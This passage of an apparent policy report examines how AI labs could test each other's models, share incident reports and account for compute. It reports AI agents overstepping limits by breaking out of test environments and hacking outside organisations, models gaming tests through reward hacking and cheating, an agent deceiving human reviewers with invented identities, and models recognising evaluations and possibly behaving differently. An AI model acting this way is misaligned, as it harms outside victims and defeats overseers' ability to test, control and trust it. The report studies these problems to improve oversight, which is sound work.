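Reports disagree about what happened to the contract, although nearly all of them rely on one article by The Information. That article's source was a person with direct knowledge of the talks, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*. Wallstreetcn dates the talks to earlier in the year, but its headline describes them as ongoing. Rai, writing on 22 September, also describes them as ongoing, but cites only The Information for this. AzerNEWS says it is unclear whether the companies finalized the agreement before OpenAI's security incidents, which included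 attacks by its agents on Hugging Face and the software service RubyGems.

Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, makes the strongest claim, that the companies reached the contracting stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. His source is a podcast's summary of other reporting. It is reasonably clear, then, that lawyers worked on a draft agreement before the autumn. No public evidence shows that anyone signed it, and the only evidence that the talks collapsed is second-hand.

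### What the tests can miss

The draft's most serious gap was that it excluded unreleased models. A lab usually runs its most capable model internally before selling it, and the model can do harm during that period. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during one of OpenAI's own tests, so a rival with access only to the commercial models could have given OpenAI a good report that same week.

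In July 2026 Elon Musk suggested that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and that rivals review models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. By September he wanted companies to give each other API access before every launch. Rivals would run their own tests and raise a public alarm if the developer left a fault unfixed, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026). Musk would include his own company, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese developers. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he said his competitors had not accepted the idea.

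A lab that will not show an unreleased model to a competitor may still show it to a government. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body with no power to approve or ban models, tests systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta before release. It removes many of the restrictions in public versions and shares its findings with the developers, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. People working on site could also examine models that a lab uses only internally.

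Even with a commercial model, a tester using an API sees only a model name and replies, and cannot tell which model produced them. A dishonest lab could recognise the tester's account and route it to a more cautious version. The test results could also become outdated without any dishonesty if the lab updated the model a week later.

Tests with relaxed safeguards can also mislead, by making a model look worse than it does in normal use. In a test by the UK institute in the summer of 2026, an Anthropic agent invented online identities to persuade human reviewers to accept malicious code. Anthropic replied that the test did not reflect its models in normal use, because the usual layers of protection were off, and OpenAI made a similar point about test conditions, as TRT Haber reports in *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*. The reply was reasonable,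 but any lab could use it to dismiss an embarrassing result found by a rival. A contract could prevent much of this argument by requiring tests both with and without the safeguards. The tested lab could also deposit a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, who would check it against the model in service. Without an auditor, the rival could send the same prompts through ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers. That would reveal a crude substitution, but probably not a small change that affects behaviour only in rare cases.

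A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. During the pilot, both Opus 4 and o3 sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a scenario was probably a test, and o3 called one "likely a honeypot", meaning a trap. OpenAI acknowledged that this made its results harder to interpret. The problem has become much worse since then. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering this possibility does not necessarily make a model behave better, but a tester cannot tell from a good score alone whether it did.

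OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). One remedy is to make the simulated tools and data more realistic, because models can recognize a test by its inconsistencies. A model's owner can see how customers use it, while a rival has to guess. OpenAI also watches its models during training and internal use, when they have less reason to suspect a test. A rival with API access cannot observe either. It may also be unable to measure how often a model recognizes a test, because the clearest sign is in the model's reasoning, and in the pilot Anthropic could not use tests that required OpenAI's models to show their reasoning.

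Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated helps little. When the UK institute asked models whether they had cheated in its cybersecurity tests, the models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Finally, a test can lose its value once the model's owner has seen it, and testing through the owner's API sends the prompts to the owner's computers. The owner might train its next model on them, perhaps in good faith, since the tests are meant to help correct faults. The model's score would then improve even if the underlying fault remained. Publishing tests, as Anthropic prefers, carries the same risk on a larger scale. A rival can guard against this by holding some tests back and writing new ones each time, which is easier now that an automated auditor can invent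 thousands of situations. If a model does well on the old tests and badly on the new ones, its owner has probably trained it to pass the old ones.

### How much a clean result proves

Imagine that a lab tells its rivals that its new model never disables the software that monitors it. A rival runs 300 independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The highest rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time comes from

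(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.01.

If a lab tests a rival's model 300 times and sees no failures, the model might still fail up to about 1% of the time at 95% confidence, or up to about 10,000 times in a million uses. When a test finds no failures, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Possible failures in a million uses |
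|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

OpenAI ran each of its scheming tasks 100 times, so a model that never schemed on a given task might still scheme in up to 3% of further runs. A rival would need tens of thousands of trials to learn much about rare failures in a model with millions of users, and each trial of an agent can involve dozens of steps.

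The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. OpenAI's jailbreak test contained about 1,200 prompts, but they were variations on 60 questions. If a model that refuses one version of a question tends to refuse the others, the test provided much less evidence than 1,200 independent trials would.

Evaluation awareness could weaken the result much more. In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 96% of trials, only about 12 of the 300 show how it acts when it thinks the situation is real. Twelve trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 22%.

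Proving that a model has a fault is far easier than proving that it has none. One failure refutes a lab's claim that its model never disables the monitor, and a few hundred trials will usually expose a common fault. The UK institute ran 475 trials on each of five OpenAI and Anthropic models, and even the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, cheated in about 37 trials. Rivals can therefore use red-teaming to find faults, but they should not treat a clean report as proof that a lab has kept a promise.

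### What each side risks

A lab that lets a competitor test its model gives the competitor many of the model's answers. The competitor could use them for distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. Anthropic's auditor, for example, would have collected about 26,000 replies from a model over 1,000 conversations with 16 replies each and 250 with 40. Ehsan adds that the tester learns what the model can do, what safeguards it has and how they fail.

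For a commercial model, the extra exposure is smaller than this suggests, because a competitor can already buy access, though it usually lacks permission to red-team the model. According to SQ Magazine, Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude around the time of the pilot over violations of its terms of service. A testing contract would allow a competitor to send unusual requests in bulk, perhaps with the filters relaxed. The owner could limit the number of requests and require the testers to work separately from the people who train models.

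The draft's ban on keeping data would require a tester to destroy the evidence for its own findings. OpenAI discovered its grader's mistakes by rereading the conversations, which it could not have done after deleting them. If the model's owner later disputed a result, neither side could settle the matter. An outside body could hold the records under seal for a fixed period, so that the parties could check a disputed result without leaving a competitor with training data.

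The owner could also protect the answers by running the rival's tests itself and returning only the scores. But then the owner would see every test and could cheat on the results. A neutral third party that both labs trusted could run the tests for them, with access to both the tests and the model.

A tester also gains commercially when a competitor looks dangerous. Inside Retail reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both prepared to sell shares to the public, and that executives at each company pressed their advisers for information about the other's plans. Some banks separated the teams working for the two companies to stop leaks. A damaging safety report just before a share sale could be worth a great deal to the company that wrote it.

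Neither lab exploited the pilot in this way. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, and OpenAI corrected its grading in Claude's favour. But less was at stake in 2025, and both labs knew that their reports on each other's models would appear on the same day. Future partners could reduce the temptation by agreeing beforehand which tests to run and what to publish. They could also let the model's owner reply in the same report, and have an outsider repeat any test whose result the owner disputes.

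Musk's proposal deliberately uses the threat of bad publicity. A company that released a model after a rival's warning could face civil or criminal claims, so it would have a strong reason to fix the fault first. Ehsan thinks the same threat is a reason voluntary testing won't last. Labs that join acquire written warnings that a court could later read, and he concludes that only a rule covering every lab would remove this disadvantage. His account of the incentives is plausible but unconfirmed, since nobody knows why the draft contract stalled, if it did. Ehsan also worries that two dominant labs could end up certifying each other, which would do little for safety and make it harder for new companies to compete.

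### One outsider testing every lab

An outside group that tests many labs' models avoids some of these problems. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which applies 17 sets of tests to models from many developers. One set measures reward hacking, in which a model passes a check without doing the task properly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 came fifth and sixth, both at 4.1%. At the other end, Grok 4.7, from Musk's company, cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

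These figures are easier to compare than the pilot's because one tester applied the same scenarios to every model and did not build them around its own product. The differences are also large enough to matter to a customer. Gray Swan points out that even a low rate adds up, since agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would cheat 8,000 times in a million opportunities.

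The order of the models depends on the test, however. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In October the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published CheatBench, another comparison of how often models take forbidden shortcuts. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%, and the next model cheated in 39% of cases, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Any OpenAI model in the index must have cheated at least that often, yet OpenAI's models took the first four places in Gray Swan's ranking. Part of the change in order may be real progress, because the labs release new models so often. The UK institute's earlier figures also favoured Anthropic, with cheating rates of 7.8% and 9.1% for Anthropic's two models and between 11.4%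 and 14.1% for OpenAI's three.

Independent testers can also have ties to AI companies. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has developed 12 new sets of tests with Nvidia, whose models appear in the tracker. Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties are a good reason to have several outsiders run such tests, though they don't show that the results are wrong and are weaker than the conflict of interest between direct competitors.

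A public tracker can compare the models on sale at least as well as a rival can, without giving any competitor another's data. Testing by a rival is worth the extra risk only if the rival uses tests it cannot safely publish, or tries a model before release, when the owner still has time to change it. The 2026 draft would have allowed the secret tests but ruled out early access.

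## Whether labs will share their incidents with rivals

Accidents can expose faults that red-teamers did not think to look for, but the lab where an accident happens usually holds most of the records, so rivals can learn from it only if that lab tells them. In the spring and summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests. How those companies handled disclosure is the best evidence so far of what labs will admit, and when.

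### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2026 separates three activities that people often treat as one. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange in which developers, researchers and governments all give and receive information. Incident reporting is formal, one-way notice to a government. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. The affected company leads the response, often under severe time pressure, and may bring in lawyers, forensic specialists and government agencies.

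The distinction matters most for near misses. The Forum argues that very broad reporting duties would overwhelm regulators with trivial cases, and that voluntary channels are better for minor events and early warning signs. It also warns that companies will share less with each other if doing so can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping the duties narrow. The argument is still reasonable, but it means rivals would hear about near misses only when a lab chooses to tell them.

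### What the Forum's members exchange

All six members signed the March 2025 agreement on weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum gives model autonomy as an example of a dangerous capability, so a lab could probably use the agreement to tell its rivals that a model had escaped from a test. But the lab could describe what the model did without explaining why nobody there noticed for a month, and a rival trying to avoid the same accident might need the explanation more.

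The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, a February 2026 report on the first year, states that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security flaws. The Forum had also used the shared material to develop guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It planned to try sharing with frontier companies outside the Forum.

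The Forum has published the agreement's categories and permitted uses, but not its text. It hasn't said how many reports each member has sent, or given an example of a member describing its own accident. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six members contribute or two or three send most of the reports.

The clearest public example of labs sharing information is about other companies' conduct. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the three labs were using the Forum to help each other detect Chinese competitors that copied their models through distillation. Such reports are easier for a lab to share than reports of its own failures, because they accuse someone else and protect the lab's own business.

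### What the law requires

California and the European Union both have rules on reporting incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how signatories can meet that requirement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta did not, though the Act still applies to it.

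| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Triggers | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights |
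| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Follow-up | The developer may amend its report | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

The California triggers are narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. The clause on deception excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. An agent that breaks into another company and copies its data, without hurting anybody, may meet none of these triggers. The European rule explicitly covers cyberattacks, so it fits such a case better, but the reporting period starts only when the company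 learns that its model was involved. It is also unclear how far the EU rules apply to a prototype that a company uses only internally.

Neither set of rules requires anyone to warn a rival. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary with the names removed, which could be too late for a lab running the same faulty test. An earlier draft set the same 15-day deadline but sent reports to the attorney general, who brings the state's lawsuits, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law sends them to an emergency agency instead, which probably makes companies somewhat less nervous about reporting, although the attorney general still enforces the law.

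### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report issued with it.

- Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the response to a related incident in early July did not understand how significant this was.
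- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. It told JFrog, the server software's developer, about the flaw the next day, and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- In the week of 13 July, Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, without knowing whose.
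- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. The next day it found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced some of them after the attack, and the two companies realised that they might be investigating the same incident.
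- On 21 July, OpenAI told the public.
- On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published an independent one the same day.

Sources differ slightly on the date of the first contact. Willison (2026) puts it on 16 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August.

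OpenAI saw the first warning signs, but Hugging Face was first to recognise an attack. It had contained the intrusion and told the police days before OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI then went public within a day, 56 days after it saw the first signs in late May. For most of that time, its leaders didn't know enough to tell rivals about the attack, so the company wasn't hiding it. An agreement to share incidents would not have helped unless the team that saw the messages had a reason to report them to the company's leaders.

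OpenAI's quick announcement is also weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. Hugging Face told OpenAI on 20 July that the address of an OpenAI server had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

Rivals seem to have learned most of what they knew from the public announcement. Anthropic says its review began after that announcement and mentions no earlier private warning, though there may have been one. Three days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly demanding more details. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and published it five weeks after the first announcement.

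Outsiders supplied some of the details before then. Hugging Face later counted more than 17,600 hacking actions and concluded that an agent had been in its systems for about two and a half days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's main findings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Redwood described the agents as chasing a score, not following a longer-term plan of their own. That diagnosis was useful to competitors because other labs also train models by rewarding success on tasks. Anthropic soon said that one of its models was similarly willing to take harmful actions to finish a task.

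### The disclosures that followed

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April. In all three incidents, the testing company Irregular had supplied an environment that both companies wrongly believed was cut off from the internet.

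Anthropic found the incidents by 24 July, told Irregular and tried to reach the affected organisations on 27 July, and published on 30 July. The first two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. This is the best example of voluntary disclosure in 2026, because Anthropic searched for incidents that no victim had reported. It also urged other labs to do similar reviews.

Meta had used the same testing company, Irregular. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that Meta learned of its incident from Irregular and promised a full account once it had the facts. Shepparton News reported that Meta publicly confirmed the incident on 5 August, after an article in The Information.

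Google took the longest to disclose its incidents. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after an article in The Wall Street Journal. Irregular said that the breaches at all the labs it had tested had the same cause and that it had told the developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google notified the authorities and made sure the three companies knew. It argued that it did not need to tell the public because its safety checks had worked and the model had stopped itself each time, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

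Google may have been right about its legal duties, and telling the victims first was sensible. But rivals still needed to know why a model that was supposed to be offline could guess a real company's password, whether or not the model stopped afterwards. Companies now have discretion over when to disclose incidents, and they evidently use it very differently. One lab published within a week of finding the testing fault, while another waited about seven weeks after hearing of the same fault.

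Some incidents first became public through outsiders. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, Australia's prime minister announced at the United Nations that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government agency in June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. The United States and China also said that month that they had set up a formal channel for telling each other about AI incidents, which the labs' own agreement does not clearly provide for the labs.

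Even when companies publish, they often leave out what a competitor would need. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, compiled 59 public cases of agents causing unintended harm between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

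### What disclosure cost

Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) sent Meta a letter about the incident two days after the company confirmed it. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He calls the attack on Hugging Face entirely foreseeable (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, take any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation.

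The most discouraging detail for another lab is that some of the evidence came from OpenAI itself. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta then described the Hugging Face attack as only one of 80 known incidents, though these were OpenAI's reports of lost control, not separate cyberattacks. OpenAI may not have volunteered the figure, since it had received an investigative subpoena in October.

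The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also argues the true extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about it. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

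The Federal Trade Commission has also been investigating, and in mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, including records of safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The evidence is mixed on whether the government is punishing companies for candour. The two companies had published the most about their accidents, but OpenAI's case was also the most serious. A person familiar with the inquiry said that its early steps came before OpenAI's July announcement and that it also covers other AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. Even so, a company's lawyers would probably notice that the demands went to the two companies that had published the most.

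### Why a lab stays silent

A lab that reports an accident pays most of the cost, while its rivals get much of the benefit. If telling the other five members of the Forum cost a lab $30 million in legal fees, lost customers and staff time, and the warning saved each of them $10 million, the group as a whole would gain $20 million, but the reporting lab would lose $30 million.

If all six labs report one such accident each, every lab pays $30 million and saves $50 million, for a gain of $20 million. But a lab that uses the other five labs' reports and hides its own accident gains $50 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating is hard to detect, because a lab that sends no reports may have had no accidents.

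Economists found the same problem when companies began to pool information about computer security. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed that sharing can let firms reach a given level of security for less money, but that each firm is tempted to use the others' information without contributing its own. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, were more hopeful, finding that sharing is worth more when firms sell similar products and compete closely, as the frontier labs do. However, their model mostly concerns defence against outside attackers, whereas a lab whose own agent attacked someone also has to admit fault.

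*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that outsiders uncovered later. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month a company disclosed an attack and by about 3.6% when a concealed one came out. Part of the difference may be a penalty for concealment, but Amir and colleagues think companies also tend to hide the worse attacks. They estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors already see about a 40% chance that it has happened. Meta and Google similarly confirmed their incidents after press reports.

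Disclosing a near miss may harm a lab less than disclosing an actual incident, since there is no victim to sue, but silence is also safer because outsiders are unlikely to find out. The warning signs that OpenAI saw in May were very valuable to other labs, but if the company had stopped its agents then, the public might never have heard about those signs.

### An intermediary, legal protection and anonymity

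A trusted intermediary can collect reports, remove trade secrets and pass on the lessons. The Forum already does something like this for its members, but those members fund and govern it. In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 organisations led by Nvidia proposed an alternative called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. It would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses, notify anyone affected, and publish lessons and reusable tests. No single vendor could control its findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The alliance was still inviting others to help write the rules when it announced the plan.

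Irregular's position in July shows why an intermediary can help. Because it supplied several labs, it could see that accidents at separate companies had the same cause, which no single lab could have known. But Irregular was partly at fault, so it had a commercial reason to keep quiet. A better intermediary could compare incidents across labs without being a supplier to any of them.

An intermediary can't protect a lab if a court can order the intermediary to hand over the lab's reports, so labs also want legal protection. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers a partial model. It limited the liability of companies that shared technical signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. Incidents involving an escaped agent often don't fit these categories well. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, points out that when a model uses access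 it should never have had, there may be no software flaw to patch or list in a catalogue of vulnerabilities.

Lawmakers could bar prosecutors and plaintiffs from using the confidential report in court, but still let them prove the same facts from logs, witnesses and the victim's records. Broader immunity would be a mistake because it would leave a company such as Hugging Face without a remedy, and labs would have less reason to prevent accidents if reporting them removed the penalty.

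Removing the reporting company's name protects it much less in this industry than in most. The Forum has six members, so a company reading another member's report has only five candidates. If the report describes a software setup that two of them use, the reader can guess correctly half the time. An outside victim, a delayed product or a sudden pause in training would narrow the list further.

The intermediary could hold a warning until three labs had reported something similar, and then describe only the common pattern. That would give the labs some anonymity, but it would delay the warning. Going by the dates of the public announcements in 2026, the first warning would have come on 5 August instead of 21 July.

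### The aviation model

American aviation solved a version of this problem after a crash that better sharing might have prevented. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew narrowly missed a mountain on approach to Dulles airport near Washington. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA jet hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

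The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots had reason to fear confessing to the FAA, which could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send in accounts of errors and near misses. NASA's analysts can call the person who filed a report with questions before removing identifying details, and they issue alerts about urgent hazards. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

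People who file reports also benefit directly, because the FAA will generally waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days and has no recent violations. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

If the same boundary applied to the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could have reported the unauthorised messages in May under protection, since it knew of no harm to an outsider at that point. Reporting the July break-in would have brought no protection. A lab would therefore have a strong reason to report a near miss before it became an accident.

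Aviation differs mainly in who reports. It has hundreds of thousands of potential reporters, most of them individuals describing their own mistakes, whereas a company reporting to five competitors can't be anonymous in the same way. A reporting system for AI labs could accept reports directly from employees, which would hide the person but often not the company. This would at least give someone like the OpenAI team member who saw the agents' messages another way to raise the alarm. It could also give management less reason to stay silent, because staff might report first.

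### Estimating the missing reports

Even a good system will miss some incidents, and a short list of incidents might mean that a lab is safe or that it is secretive. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked.

The same method works with two lists of incidents. Suppose that a lab lists 40 incidents over a year and outsiders independently find 20, of which 8 are on both lists. The outsiders' 20 act as a sample of everything that happened. The lab had listed 8 of them, or 40%. If it also listed 40% of all incidents, then its 40 entries are 40% of the total:

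estimated total = 40 × 20 / 8 = 100.

The two lists together contain 40 + 20 − 8 = 52 different incidents, so about 48 of the estimated 100 would be on neither. The estimate is rough because the overlap is small. If 6 incidents matched instead of 8, the estimated total would be 133, and if 10 matched, it would be 80.

The larger problem is that both sides are likely to find the same conspicuous cases. An agent that breaks into a well-known company leaves a victim and a public trail, while one that briefly reaches the internet and stops may leave only a line in a log. The overlap is then too large for the formula, and the estimate comes out too low. An example with the same totals shows by how much:

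| | On the lab's list | On the outsiders' list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous incidents | 15 | 8 | 6 | 15 × 8 / 6 = 20 |
| Quiet incidents | 25 | 12 | 2 | 25 × 12 / 2 = 150 |
| Sum of the two estimates | 40 | 20 | 8 | 170 |

Treating all the incidents alike gives an estimate of 100, while separating them by severity gives 170. Separating them therefore removes part of the error, but it can't account for incidents that neither side had any chance of finding.

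The two lists also have to be independent, and in practice they rarely are. Meta and Google confirmed their incidents after journalists had found them, so those cases would appear on both lists without having been reported independently. Manifold's 59 cases come from public reports, many of them from the companies themselves, so they can't serve as the second list either. The method could work if a lab and an outside group first agreed on what counts as one incident, then each gave an auditor a sealed list on the same day. Without that agreement, an auditor could count three incidents or six in Anthropic's review, depending on whether they counted organisations or test runs.

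Checking a random sample of a lab's logs would avoid the bias towards conspicuous cases, but the sample would have to be very large. Anthropic found 6 affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. An outsider who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the 6. Automated searches of the complete logs would do much better, provided the outsider can tell whether the logs are complete.

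## How labs could account for their computing power to one another

A lab's logs help outsiders only if the logs are complete. Compute accounting is one way to check this, because each chip provides a known number of hours and the lab has to account for all of them in its records. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or soon. Compute comes in measurable units, and only a few companies have enough of it to build frontier models.

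Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for pacing needs such accounts, even a plan that never mentions compute, because a lab could break almost any rule by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching. If a lab promised not to use a new model in its own research for 60 days, a checker would have to confirm that no internal job ran the model, that no outside company was using it for the lab's research, and that the lab had no chips beyond those being checked. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, calls the accounts verified compute allocation disclosures, or VCAD. A week later, Dean and Larsen published a method for producing them.

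### From log entries to published shares

Dean and Larsen start with a log that covers every GPU-hour a company uses. An entry for research lists the owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets, along with any jobs or AI agents the work started and the agent, if any, that started the work. One agent can start hundreds of experiments, and without a record of what it started, an auditor might mistake it for an ordinary coding assistant. An entry for a customer's request gives the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trains on it. It also includes the conversation, unless the customer's contract forbids the company to keep it.

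The company then converts the hours to H100-equivalents, and the ratio it chooses can change the result substantially. Suppose a lab does its research on 300,000 new chips and serves customers on 600,000 H100s. Research takes 50% of the lab's compute if each new chip counts as two H100s, and 60% if each counts as three. Both ratios could be defensible, since a new chip may be twice as fast at one task and three times as fast at another. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios, but rivals would do better to agree on them in advance.

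Next, people and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, running experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, and using models internally to help with any of these. Dean and Larsen also count work that improves both safety and capabilities as capabilities work. Finally, the company estimates how much compute was idle, which covers spare machines, downtime and new equipment not yet in use.

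The result is a short table of shares. Dean and Larsen give one invented example of a lab racing ahead and another of the same lab after it has moved compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the lab also trains on the results | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
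| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen describe the 2% as part of the 19%, but the shares add up to 100% only if the 2% is separate. The 1% in the last column is their 20% for all capabilities work minus their 19% for capabilities research. Total capabilities work falls from 66% to 20%.

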